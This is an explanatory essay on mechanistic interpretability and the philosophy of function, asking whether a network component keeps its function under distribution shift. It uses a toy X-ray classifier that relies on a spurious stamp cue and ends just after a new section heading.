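# Does a learned component keep its function when deployment inputs differ from training inputs?

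## What a learned component is and what can change in deployment

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input might encode an X-ray or a page of text, and the output a diagnosis or a probability for each possible next word. The numbers the program multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers design a training process that sets the weights, rather than writing them by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

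Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms afterwards. Researchers regularly say that part of a network is "for" something, such as a neuron for detecting dogs or a circuit for copying a name, usually after studying that part on a limited set of inputs. In deployment the network receives other inputs, and it is not obvious that the part is still for the same thing, or even what that would mean.

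### How training sets the weights

Training needs a stock of examples, each with a right answer, and a loss function, which scores how far the network's output lies from that answer. An algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have lowered the loss, and shifts the weight a little that way. Then it does the same with more examples, very many times over. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write the quantity that training drives down as an average:

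$$\hat{R}(f; p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The $n$ examples come from the training distribution $p$, which describes the kinds of input the network was trained on and how often each kind occurred.

Because the formula is an average, common inputs affect the weights much more than rare ones do. An input that never occurs in training adds nothing to the sum. The network will still produce some output for it, but that output is a by-product of weights set by other inputs. Models trained on one distribution often do well on another, but Wiles and colleagues say it is not clear why they should.

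### Neurons, heads, directions and circuits

A component, in the broad sense, is any part of a trained network that someone might assign a function to. Most current language models are transformers, whose parts pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text has its own list. Each part reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that, at any depth in the network, the stream equals the encoded input plus everything that earlier parts have added. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that a part's output can therefore influence any later part, including one many layers further on.

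The smallest candidate for a component is a neuron, a single number computed inside the network. Neurons are easy to list and to intervene on one at a time, but many respond to several unrelated things. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, which no single label would describe.

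An attention head is larger than a neuron and moves information from one position in the text to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides this work between two sets of weights. One determines which positions the head reads from, and the other determines what information it takes from them and writes into the stream. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, but each head outputs a list of numbers rather than a single one, and most heads, like neurons, have several functions.

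A direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, of the form $d = \alpha a_i + \beta a_j + \dots + b$, where the $a$'s are neuron values. Directions often match human concepts better than single neurons do. However, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not in the network, so a researcher has to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model, and there are infinitely many possible directions.

A circuit is a small, connected subset of a network's components that together produce some behaviour.

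Some researchers use "component" more narrowly. Mueller and colleagues mostly reserve it for neurons and heads, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, which are places where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Singling out a direction involves such a hypothesis, whereas a neuron exists regardless of any theory about it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and suggest judging a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. If they are right, two people can disagree about what a component does because they have divided the network differently.

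### Two meanings of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a map that assigns each item in one set an item in another. Every component has such a function, called its input-output map. A simple neuron, for instance, might compute $\max(0,\, w \cdot x + b)$. It multiplies the incoming numbers $x$ by the weights $w$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Once $w$ and $b$ are set, the map gives an output for every possible $x$, including inputs that never appeared in training.

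In ordinary speech, a function is what something is for. Hearts pump blood and make a whooshing noise, but only pumping is their function. The philosopher Frances Egan uses this example in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* to distinguish a function from an accidental effect, and separately warns against confusing the mathematical sense of the word with this one. Coelho Mollo, in *Against computational perspectivalism*, divides the ordinary meaning further, into what a part causally contributes to the behaviour of the whole and what it is supposed to do, as a calculator is supposed to get its sums right.

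A component can keep computing the same map in a new environment but no longer serve its purpose there. The clearest example comes from the study of vision. David Marr proposed that early vision computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, an operation that takes in light intensities and returns a smoothed measure of how sharply they change from place to place. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, by Egan, calls this kind of description "environment-neutral" because it holds whatever the eye is pointed at. Whether the operation helps an animal to see depends on the animal's surroundings. It helps in ours because sharp changes in brightness that show up at several scales tend to coincide with real boundaries, such as the edge of an object or a shadow. Egan's second example is Shimon Ullman's proposed mechanism for recovering the shape of a moving object, which computes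 the one rigid shape that fits three views of four points. It succeeds because most things in our world are rigid. Among jellyfish, which are not rigid, it would carry out the same computation and get many shapes wrong.

So a description of the map does not by itself give the purpose. Someone has to add facts about the surroundings in which the map does some good. (Egan goes further and argues that computational explanations have no essential need of the purpose at all, which is a disputed view.)

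### Frozen weights, changed surroundings

Ordinary deployment doesn't change a model's weights, so unless the model is retrained, each component's input-output map stays the same as it was at the end of training. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation normally does so because its input includes the earlier messages, while its weights stay the same.

Whether a component keeps its function depends on what "function" means. If it means the map from inputs to outputs, the component always keeps its function, but this is trivially true. If it means what the component is for, the answer may depend on things outside the component, which can change a good deal even when the component itself does not.

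One thing that can change in deployment is the input that reaches the component. A component deep in a network receives the outputs of earlier parts of the network, so an unusual photograph can produce a combination of numbers that the component never received in training. The component still computes an output for that combination, but no training example tested whether that output was useful.

The way later parts respond to the component's output can also change. Their weights are frozen too, but they respond to that output together with everything else in the stream. Suppose a later neuron switches on only when its total input passes 10. In training, the component supplied 4 and the other parts typically supplied 7, so the total was 11 and the neuron switched on. In deployment, the component still supplies 4 but the other parts supply 3, so the total is 7 and the neuron stays off, as it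 would without the component.

The last thing that can change is whether the result helps. The network can compute just as it did in training and still give the wrong answer, because the right answer has changed or because the cue that used to predict it no longer does.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the inputs met in deployment and those met in training. Researchers usually classify shifts by which factors change in $P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) includes a fictional dialogue in which a graduate student remarks that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on new inputs that do not overlap with the training inputs.

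When only $P(X)$ changes, some inputs become more common and others less common, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Wiles and colleagues distinguish inputs that were rare in training from inputs that were absent. In their toy example of coloured shapes, training might include few or no red shapes, while the test includes as many red shapes as shapes of any other colour.

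The correlation between a cue and the answer can also change. Suppose the task is to name the shape, and in training nearly every ellipse is blue and nearly every heart is red. A network can score well by relying on colour, but its score collapses when colours and shapes later mix freely, even though it has seen every colour and every shape before. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes the extreme case, a training set in which every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so either colour or shape alone is enough to give the answer.

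The differences between these shifts matter in practice. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods for making networks robust. Pretraining on other data and artificially varying the training images often helped, but the best method for one dataset and shift was not reliably the best for another. Calling a network "robust to shift" without naming the shift is therefore a weak claim, and presumably the same is true for a component.

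A new task or context is a bigger change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes a domain, which is the kind of input and how often each occurs, from a task, which is the set of possible answers and the rule linking inputs to them. The task can change while the domain stays the same. For example, when a platform rewrites its rules, a filter trained to flag banned posts receives the same posts as before, but some of the right answers have changed. The distinction is less clear for language models, because the instruction that sets the task is part of the input, so a new task also means a new input.

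### The cue-reader

In a toy example, a network classifies X-rays as "yes" or "no" for whether a disease is present, and half the true answers are yes. One component detects without error whether there is a stamp in the corner of the image, and signals "yes" if there is and "no" if there isn't. The rest of the network follows this signal when there is one and otherwise guesses.

Staff at the hospitals that supplied the training images stamped the scans of patients they already suspected, and the stamp matched the right answer 95% of the time. The hospital where the network is deployed mostly stamps scans that staff have already cleared, so the stamp matches the right answer 10% of the time.

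How much does the component help? Mueller and colleagues give a standard formula for the effect of a component: take some measure of the network's output with the component at its natural value, then subtract the same measure with the component set to a replacement value. If the measure is accuracy over a stated set of inputs, the difference is the component's contribution on those inputs. (Removing a component's influence in this way is called ablation, and there are better and worse ways to do it.)

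| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the component | 95% | 10% |
| Accuracy without it | 50% | 50% |
| Contribution, in percentage points | +45 | −40 |

The component applies the same map in both columns, turning "stamp" into "yes" and "no stamp" into "no" without error at every hospital. But its contribution changes from strongly helpful to strongly harmful.

In this set-up, the component's contribution is the percentage of cases where cue and answer agree, minus 50, so it crosses zero when the stamp predicts the answer no better than chance. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) uses the same agreement rate, measured on the training data, to quantify the strength of a misleading correlation. The 50 is the percentage accuracy of the rest of the network without the component. If the other parts could reach 70% on their own at both hospitals, the same component would contribute +25 points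 in training and −60 in deployment. A component's contribution therefore always depends on both the inputs and the rest of the network.

The stamp is also still informative in deployment despite the low figure, because a network that answered the opposite of the signal would be right 90% of the time. The figure alone is not enough to identify what kind of shift took place. If the hospital had kept its old stamping habit but asked the network to say yes for healthy patients, agreement would have fallen from 95% to 5%, a similar drop caused by a change of task.

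*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a trained network much like the cue-reader. Its task was to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that the digit's shape could give the right answer at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training produced a network with 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A second network, trained on grey versions of the images, scored 73.5% and 73.0%. The first network's results show that reversing the relation between colour and label can sharply reduce a trained network's accuracy. They do not measure any component's contribution, because the grey-image network was trained separately and nobody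 removed a colour-reading part from the first network and tested what remained.

Judging whether a component like the cue-reader has kept its function requires a series of decisions, and their order matters because each one limits the options for the next.

1. Which part of the network is under discussion, and where are its edges?
2. Which sense of "function" is at issue: what training kept the component for, what it contributes now, or what people want from the system?
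3. What does the component do on training inputs, and what evidence supports that?
4. Should the description name a fixed category ("detects the stamp") or a relation to something that the context supplies?
5. Which other functions fit everything seen in training and differ only elsewhere?
6. What has changed between training and deployment, and does the function, in the chosen sense, survive a test on inputs with that change?
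7. If the component now does harm or nothing, does the fault lie in the component, in what reaches it, in what later parts do with its output, or in the world's no longer matching the cue to the answer?

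## Choosing what "function" means: training history, present contribution or intended use

Suppose three people at the new hospital disagree about the function of the cue-reader, the component that turns "stamp" into "yes". An engineer who has read the training records calls it a disease indicator, because its agreement with the diagnosis is the reason training gave it any influence. A colleague who has just removed it and seen accuracy rise from 10% to 50% says its function here is to cause mistakes. The radiologist who bought the system calls the component faulty, because the system is meant to diagnose disease and the component makes the diagnoses worse.

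People can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether a component kept its function, because they use "function" in different senses. Philosophers developed a theory for each sense before anyone trained a large language model, mostly to explain things like hearts, kidneys and can openers. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists much the same options for artefacts in general. Some philosophers define an artefact's function by what its designer intended, and others by what users do with it. Others define it by its causal role in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in an email system, or by its history of selection and use.

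It helps to separate having a function from performing it. A clock with a dead battery isn't telling the time, but that is still its function. Some accounts of function allow something to have a function it isn't performing, and others don't. Much of the disagreement about distribution shift comes from this difference.

### Function as training history

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This gives a reason for singling out pumping: hearts are there because they pump and not because they thump. But the formula is in the present tense, and what an organ does today cannot have brought it into existence. Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, made this complaint about a later statement of Wright's view. Her own definition refers to the past explicitly. Roughly, an item has the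 "proper function" of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy, or some other reproduction, of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists because they did.
2. It is the product of an earlier device that had the job of getting F done, and that normally does so by making items of this sort.

Karen Neander defended a similar account for biology, in which a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led natural selection to favour it. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function.

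A deployed component fits Millikan's first condition fairly well. The hospital's network is a copy of a weights file that the developers shipped because the network did well in their tests. Its cue-reader is therefore a copy of a component that did a useful job, and it is there partly because of that job. Developers keep using the training algorithm because it produces components that lower the loss, so the algorithm arguably satisfies the second condition.

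Neither condition describes what happens during training, though. The algorithm makes no copies; it adjusts the same weights again and again. Justin Garson's extension of the theory helps here. Garson lets functions come from differential retention as well as differential reproduction, with the brain as the main example: some connections between nerve cells persist because of what they do while their competitors disappear, and none of them has offspring. Garson also requires a population whose members compete. Otherwise a hard rock that outlasts the soft ones on a beach would have the function of resisting the sea. (Whether weights compete in the right way is one of several places where the comparison between gradient descent and natural selection needs care.)

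A simplified version of the cue-reader shows what retention amounts to in a network. Let $s$ be $+1$ when the component signals "yes" and $-1$ when it signals "no", and let $y$ be $+1$ for a patient with the disease and $-1$ for one without. Suppose the rest of the network multiplies the signal by a single weight $v$, so that the output is $vs$, and suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - vs)^2$. Each training step then changes $v$ by

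$$\Delta v = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[ys] - v\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive step size and $\mathbb{E}[ys]$ is the share of training cases in which signal and diagnosis agree, minus the share in which they disagree. With 95% agreement this is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$, so $v$ climbs from zero and settles at $0.90$. If stamps had matched the diagnosis only half the time, $\mathbb{E}[ys]$ would have been zero, $v$ would have stayed at zero, and the component would have had no influence on the output. At the new hospital the figure is $0.10 - 0.90 = -0.80$, so training there would have reversed the sign.

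The agreement between stamp and disease therefore explains why the component has its influence, so on the history account its function is to indicate disease through the stamp. The component may have other effects, such as slightly changing the activation of a neuron that no later part of the network responds to. Those effects don't help explain why the component has its influence, so on this account they are not its function, just as making a thumping sound is not the heart's function.

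The selected-effect account is strongest on cases where something fails to perform its function. Millikan points out that we still call a diseased heart a heart when it cannot pump, and a defective can opener a can opener even if it never opens a can. Mating displays would still be mating displays even if most of them attracted no mate. So a low success rate in deployment is no evidence that a component has lost its selected-effect function.

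If training history determines function, the cue-reader keeps its function at the new hospital, because nothing that happens there can change what happened in training, but it fails to perform that function 90% of the time. The component is not defective, since its weights have not changed since training. It is now outside what Millikan calls Normal conditions, the circumstances in which its ancestors succeeded. The engineer is right in this sense of "function". But the function would survive any shift, so its survival gives the hospital no reason to trust the component.

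### When training has more than one stage

Several philosophers have applied the history account to language models. Most of them ask whether a pattern of activity inside a model represents things such as grapefruits and governments, or only the words for them. They start from teleosemantics, the view that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce because it carried information about flies, then the same pattern in a frog today has the function of carrying information about flies. It therefore represents flies, even when a drifting speck triggers it.

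Iwan Williams (2026) uses this example in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* to argue against extending the approach to AI. Williams counts Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) and Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who extend it, with supervised learning or reinforcement learning in the role that natural selection played for the frog. On their view, if training selected an internal state because it carried information about something outside the model, carrying that information became the state's function.

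For a language model, defining function by training history raises the question of which stage of training counts. Pre-training rewards the model for predicting the next token of human-written text. Fine-tuning then rewards something else, often answers that human raters prefer. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two ways a model could acquire functions that involve the world as well as words. Fine-tuning on preferences can supply them explicitly, since raters mark down false answers. Pre-training alone may supply them in limited domains, where the best way to predict the text is to keep track of what it describes.

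Pre-training and fine-tuning can select the same component for opposite effects. Suppose many documents repeat a popular falsehood, and pre-training strengthens a component that recognises the lead-up to it, because this helps predict the false sentence. Fine-tuning then rewards true answers. The easiest change may be to leave the component alone and alter how later parts respond to it, so that its signal now lowers the probability of the falsehood. Fine-tuning would then keep the component, with its input-output map unchanged, because it helps the model avoid the falsehood it was originally selected for helping to repeat.

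Biologists face a similar problem with traits that evolved for one use and persist for another. In 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only recent selection, so that a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has recently maintained it. By this definition, the component in the example has its fine-tuned effect as its function. The result is less comfortable for a component that fine-tuning never exercised. That component survives because no example changed its weights, so recent training did not maintain it for any effect and, read strictly, the definition gives it no function. A claim about selected-effect function in a language model should therefore specify the training stage.

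Florin Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about extending teleosemantics from frogs to language models. It argues, against Coelho Mollo and Millière, that the theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for linguistic adequacy, and Cojocariu thinks the theory loses its explanatory force there. This is a fair objection to the claim that a component represents flies or diseases. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the component has some selected-effect function, because training can also select a component for helping to predict the next word.

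### Function as present role

Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), thought it was a mistake to focus on where things come from. He rejected the assumption that scientists cite a function to explain why an item is present. That kind of explanation works for a sundial, because someone put the pointer there to cast a shadow on the dial. But no one put hearts into vertebrates for a reason. In his view, citing what a heart does helps explain how the larger system, the body, moves food and oxygen around, but not why the heart is there.

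His definition makes function relative to such an explanation. A part $x$ of a system $s$ has the function of doing $\phi$, relative to an analysis of how $s$ manages to do $\psi$, if two things hold:

- $x$ is capable of doing $\phi$ in $s$;
- the analysis adequately explains the capacity of $s$ to do $\psi$, and does so partly by appeal to $x$'s capacity to do $\phi$.

An assembly line illustrates role functions. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever we mention to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the same worker can have a different function for each. In 2001, Carl Craver tied role functions more closely to mechanisms, so that describing a part's role means placing it in an organised system with the parts it acts on and the parts that act on it.

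Defining function by present contribution is close to what interpretability researchers do when they trace a circuit. They choose a behaviour, look for the parts that produce it, and describe each part by what it supplies to the others. They can do this without knowing the model's training history.

A component's causal-role function is not the same as the contribution that ablation measures. In one of Cummins's examples, the left kidney has the function of clearing waste from the blood, even though someone with a healthy right kidney could manage without it. If only indispensable parts had functions, neither kidney of a healthy person would have one. Similarly, if the X-ray network had two identical cue-readers, either of which was enough to settle the answer, removing one would change nothing, so its measured contribution would be zero at every hospital. It would still have a role in explaining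 how the network reaches its answers.

Critics often object that on this account everything has a function. Cummins considers an analysis of "circulatory noise", the sum of all the sounds that blood vessels and organs make, in which the heart supplies the throb. He replies that such an analysis is hardly worth giving. An analysis is worth giving when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and when a lot depends on how the parts are organised. For example, it is informative to learn how a machine that stores ones and zeros can solve a logic problem, because the two capacities are so different.

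The cue-reader is an awkward case by that standard. Its capacity to output "yes" for stamps explains why the network outputs "yes" for stamps, but this explanation does little more than restate the behavior. A more interesting explanation, of how the network diagnosed disease, has to include the staff at the training hospitals and their stamping habit. The network and those staff together formed the system that could diagnose disease. Moving the network to another hospital removed it from that system, even though its weights were unchanged.

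### Can a component fail at a causal role?

Under Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing $\phi$ only if it can do $\phi$, so a heart too diseased to pump does not have the function of pumping. A part can keep a capacity without using it, as a stamp detector does when it receives no stamps for a month.

Millikan takes this as a sign that Cummins has defined something other than purpose. In Cummins's sense, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to make rain. But a cloud that makes no rain is not defective, because clouds were never supposed to do anything. Millikan thinks Cummins has a good theory of what it is to function *as* something, in the way that a rock can function as a paperweight even though that is not its purpose.

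The cue-reader illustrates this. Relative to the network's success at the training hospitals, its role was to supply the right answer. At the new hospital, the network has no comparable success but steadily tends to be wrong, and the cue-reader is central to explaining that tendency. Its role has therefore changed. Calling the change a failure requires a preference for correct diagnoses, which the analysis does not include. A component can therefore stop playing a bare causal role, but it cannot fail at that role the way a can opener can fail to open cans.

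For many purposes, a causal-role description is enough. If a colleague with ablation results wants to know what the component does on the tested inputs, a causal-role description answers that question. The description must specify those inputs, because the component may not play the same role on others.

Gualtiero Piccinini and colleagues, notably Corey Maley, add a standard for malfunction without appealing to history. On their account, a function is a stable contribution to a goal of an organism. For body parts, these goals include survival and reproduction. An artefact has a function because it contributes to the goals of the organisms that make and use it. A heart that cannot pump is malfunctioning because hearts as a type regularly keep animals alive and this one does not.

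Here the difficulty is deciding what "regularly" ranges over. Suppose a company has sold copies of the X-ray network to many hospitals, all with the same number of scans, and a share $q$ of them stamp as the training hospitals did while the rest stamp as the new hospital does. If one reads "regularly" as "on average", the cue-reader's contribution in percentage points is

$$45q - 40(1 - q) = 85q - 40$$

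which is positive when $q$ is above about 47%. With 80% of hospitals on the old habit, the component has the function of supporting diagnosis and malfunctions at the other 20%. With only 30% on the old habit, it makes no stable contribution and so has no such function anywhere, including the hospitals where it works perfectly. A hospital could change the status of its own copy by persuading other hospitals to change their paperwork. Defenders can reply that each kind of hospital deserves separate treatment, which is sensible, but then someone has to say which differences between hospitals are big enough to count.

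### Function as intended use

A can opener is for opening cans because people made it for that purpose. A diagnostic network is also an artefact, so it is natural to identify its functions by what people want from it. This is easy for the network as a whole but harder for its parts.

Christopher Hurshman (2024) argues that the components of an opaque neural network have no functions that come from anyone's intentions. An engineer who puts a spring in a clock has a belief about what it will do there, but no engineer had such a belief about the cue-reader, and most developers could not have said that their network contained a stamp detector. If intended functions require beliefs about the mechanism, the parts of a trained network have no intended functions, even when the network as a whole has a clear purpose.

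Iwan Williams's paper, listed in the 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), defines deployment function in two steps. First, a system has the deployment function of doing G if agents design, deploy or use it to do G, whatever its training objective was. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next token. Second, a component of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F. The agents' intentions need only concern the whole system, so a component can have a deployment function even if nobody knows it exists.

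Williams's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this and couldn't have found out. Williams holds that forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted the concrete for.

The example answers Hurshman's point about beliefs, but it is less good at showing that function depends on intentions rather than history. Builders presumably repeated the recipes that held up in harbours and gave up on the ones that crumbled. If so, the minerals were also there because of the plates, which is roughly what the history account requires. The chatbot separates the two accounts better. If a company takes a model trained only to predict the next token and deploys it to answer questions, a component that helps with the answers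 has that as its deployment function, although no stage of training selected it for correctness.

Williams claims three advantages for deployment functions. Unlike causal roles, they allow for malfunction, because people want the system to behave in a certain way and a component can fail to support that behavior. A component can therefore also misrepresent, by failing to carry information about P when that is its function. History-based functions share these two advantages, but Williams says they lack the third, which is relevance to the questions that interpretability researchers ask. Those researchers want to predict failures and make models serve present uses, and it may not matter to them whether the model was trained for the same uses.

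The last claim seems about half right. A hospital deciding whether to keep the network cares about diagnosis and very little about how the weights were trained. But someone predicting where the network will fail next has good reason to ask what training rewarded. If they learn that stamps agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of training cases, they can suspect that the network will fail wherever the staff stamp differently.

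Distribution shift also exposes a problem in the definition itself. A component has the deployment function F if it *contributes* to G by doing F. The cue-reader has never contributed to correct diagnosis at the new hospital. Read strictly, the definition therefore gives it no deployment function there, and a component without a function cannot malfunction. Millikan raised the same objection to Cummins. Williams describes malfunction as failing to make a "characteristic contribution", which would solve the problem if there were a way to settle what is characteristic of a component. We could go by how it behaved in training, which brings back part of the history account, or by how other copies behave at other hospitals, which brings back the problem with $q$.

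Perhaps the most workable reading of "function" fixes the scope of the intended use in advance. If the makers sell the network for diagnosing chest X-rays at any hospital, the cue-reader has a function because it helps with diagnosis at some of those hospitals, and it malfunctions at the one where stamps mean the opposite. If that hospital acquires the network only for its own patients, the cue-reader never had a diagnostic function there and is more accurately called harmful than broken.

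A component can also have different functions for different users in deployment. Suppose an archivist at the same hospital uses the same network to sort stamped films from unstamped ones. The cue-reader works perfectly for that purpose but is dangerous for the radiologist, even though the weights are the same. Both assessments can be true, so the statement "the component still works" is ambiguous unless it specifies the use.

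How training history, present contribution and intended use fit together is an open research question. Research topics in the Pioneer Centre for AI's Danish programme *Functions and Representations in AI Systems* include how a component's function relates to the whole system's task and to the training objective, and what designers' and users' intentions add. Williams and several others who wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* take part in the programme.

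### The same weights by accident

A well-known thought experiment separates the accounts more sharply than any real network could. In Donald Davidson's version, lightning strikes a swamp and the molecules happen to form an exact replica of Davidson, called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps blood as well as anyone's, but the accounts disagree about whether pumping blood is its function.

Millikan, who describes a similar double, says its heart has no proper function, because the heart is not a copy of anything and nothing with a purpose produced it. The same is true of the double's eyes. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is, and is not trying to match everyone's judgement about every imaginable case. Litmus paper turning red is an excellent sign of acid, but it is not what acidity consists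 in. In the same way, a complicated structure that does something useful is an excellent sign of a history of selection, since nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever come about without one.

In the network version, a random number generator fills a file with weights that all happen to match those of the hospital's network. For a small network of a million 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$, a number with about 4.8 million digits. Millikan can therefore say that this isn't going to happen, as she does about bodies.

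However improbable the accidental twin is, it and the trained network give the same answer to every possible X-ray, so they behave identically under any shift in inputs. Yet on the history account, the trained network contains a disease indicator, while nothing in the twin has a function. So having a selected-effect function does not by itself affect how a component behaves on new inputs.

Training history does matter as evidence. Suppose someone tests two networks on the same ten scans without seeing their weights, and both get all ten right. One network was trained and the other has random weights. The random network was probably just lucky, but the trained network's success gives some reason to expect a correct answer on an eleventh scan of the same kind, because its training favoured correct answers on such scans.

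The other accounts treat the twins alike. Their components have the same causal roles. If the hospital installs the random file and uses it for diagnosis, its components have the same deployment functions too, and Williams says that these hold independently of any facts about training. In Cummins's example of an artefact in this position, a stone fragment falls from a ruined building and lodges upright in a mosaic, and for centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. Cummins is willing to say that standard use can give such a thing a function, but that function cannot explain why the stone is there.

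Some people feel that Swampman's heart must be for pumping because of how it is built, whoever uses it and wherever it came from. AI alignment researchers have discussed making this idea precise by looking at an object's shortest description. Some objects are most briefly described as the solution to a problem, such as "whatever does best at this task, within these limits". The weights of a network that plays Go are a good candidate. Listing every weight takes a very long message, but much of the list follows from a short account of the architecture and the training objective, with some random detail left over. A network that got the same weights by accident would have the same short description, so on this view its parts would have purposes even though it was never trained.

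This might serve as a test for signs of optimisation, but it is weaker as a theory of function. A rock also has a short description, in terms of the physics that formed it, and we don't conclude that the rock has a purpose. Even for the Go network, "these weights look like the result of optimising for wins" is a claim about what best describes the weights. Inferring what any component is supposed to do takes a further step, which is harder for a single neuron than for the whole network.

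Training starts from random weights, so in a network with millions of neurons, a few will compute something useful by chance before the first training example arrives. On Garson's retention account, such a neuron has no function at first and acquires one when training keeps it, or increases its influence, because of what it does.

### Doing without functions

The many accounts of function agree so little that one might prefer to drop the notion. Daniel Dennett holds a moderate form of this position. He thinks there is no deep fact about what anything is for, whether a wing or a hammer, and that all we can find out is which descriptions in terms of purpose predict better than others. On his view, there was no moment when the function of early wings really changed as they turned from balancing aids into gliding aids.

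Paul Sheldon Davies attacks the history account's treatment of malfunction, which is its strongest point. If an item belongs to the selected type only when it has the property that selection favoured, then an item without that property is not a member of the type and so cannot be a defective member. Malfunction in the historical sense would then be impossible. Millikan would answer that membership depends on descent, so a diseased heart is still a heart because it comes from hearts. This works reasonably well for organs, and also for a corrupted copy of a network, which can be compared with the original. It is less clear what would make one neuron in a newly trained network a failed member of some type.

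Egan's view that computational explanations don't essentially depend on purposes lends some support to the same conclusion about networks in particular. The Pioneer Centre for AI also notes that some researchers have recently dismissed functions as irrelevant to what language models represent.

A researcher who agreed with the sceptics could describe the cue-reader without using the word "function": "It signals 'yes' if and only if the image has a stamp. With the rest of the network as it is, it raises accuracy by 45 percentage points on scans from the training hospitals and lowers it by 40 at this one. The hospital wants accurate diagnoses." This description seems to leave out little of practical importance. It doesn't raise the question of whether the component is malfunctioning, on which the accounts disagree, and the hospital can decide what to do without answering it.

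The description leaves out why the network has a stamp detector. A sceptic can add, still in plain causal terms, that training strengthened the detector because stamps usually agreed with the diagnosis. But this fully states the selected-effect function without calling it a function. The sceptics therefore have a good case against using the word "function" without qualification, but a weaker one against the facts that each account picks out. Their causal wording is a sound default for a written report on a component.

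### Verdicts on the cue-reader

| Account | Function at the training hospitals | At the new hospital | Is the component malfunctioning there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effect | Indicating disease by way of the stamp | Same function, mostly unperformed | No, the component is intact and its circumstances have changed |
| Causal role | Supplying the right answer | A different role, in producing wrong answers | The question does not arise without an outside standard |
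| Goal contribution | Supporting diagnosis | Depends on how many other hospitals count, and which | Yes, if copies elsewhere regularly help |
| Deployment | Supporting diagnosis | Same function if the intended use covers many hospitals, none if it covers only this one | Yes in the first case, no in the second |
| No functions | None, only a map and a contribution of +45 points | The same map and a contribution of −40 points | The question does not arise |

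The accounts are rivals as theories of what functions are. As tools they compete much less, because people ask about components for different reasons.

We need the selected-effect function to explain why a component exists, or to predict whether training another network on similar data would produce a similar one. Anyone planning to retrain the network also needs it, because retraining on the old scans would strengthen the stamp detector again. A claim about this function should name the training data and, for a language model, the training stage.

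Someone about to edit or remove a component needs to know its causal role on a stated set of inputs. Most published claims about circuits are also best read as describing this role, even when their wording suggests something broader. "This head copies names" usually means that, on the prompts the researchers used, the head copies names and this affects the model's output.

Deployment function is the relevant notion for deciding whether to rely on a system, with the intended use specified precisely enough to tell whether it covers a given hospital. A company that maintains thousands of copies may also find the goal-contribution account useful, because it focuses on how the copies perform across sites and so helps identify which sites are exceptions.

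The most common mistake is to show that a component has a function in one sense and then rely on it having that function in another sense. The engineer has evidence of why training kept the cue-reader, but the radiologist hears that the component "is for indicating disease" and takes this as a reason to believe its signal. The longer statement "training kept this component because it indicated disease at the hospitals that supplied the scans" would have prompted the radiologist to ask about the stamps.

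## Finding out what a component does on training inputs

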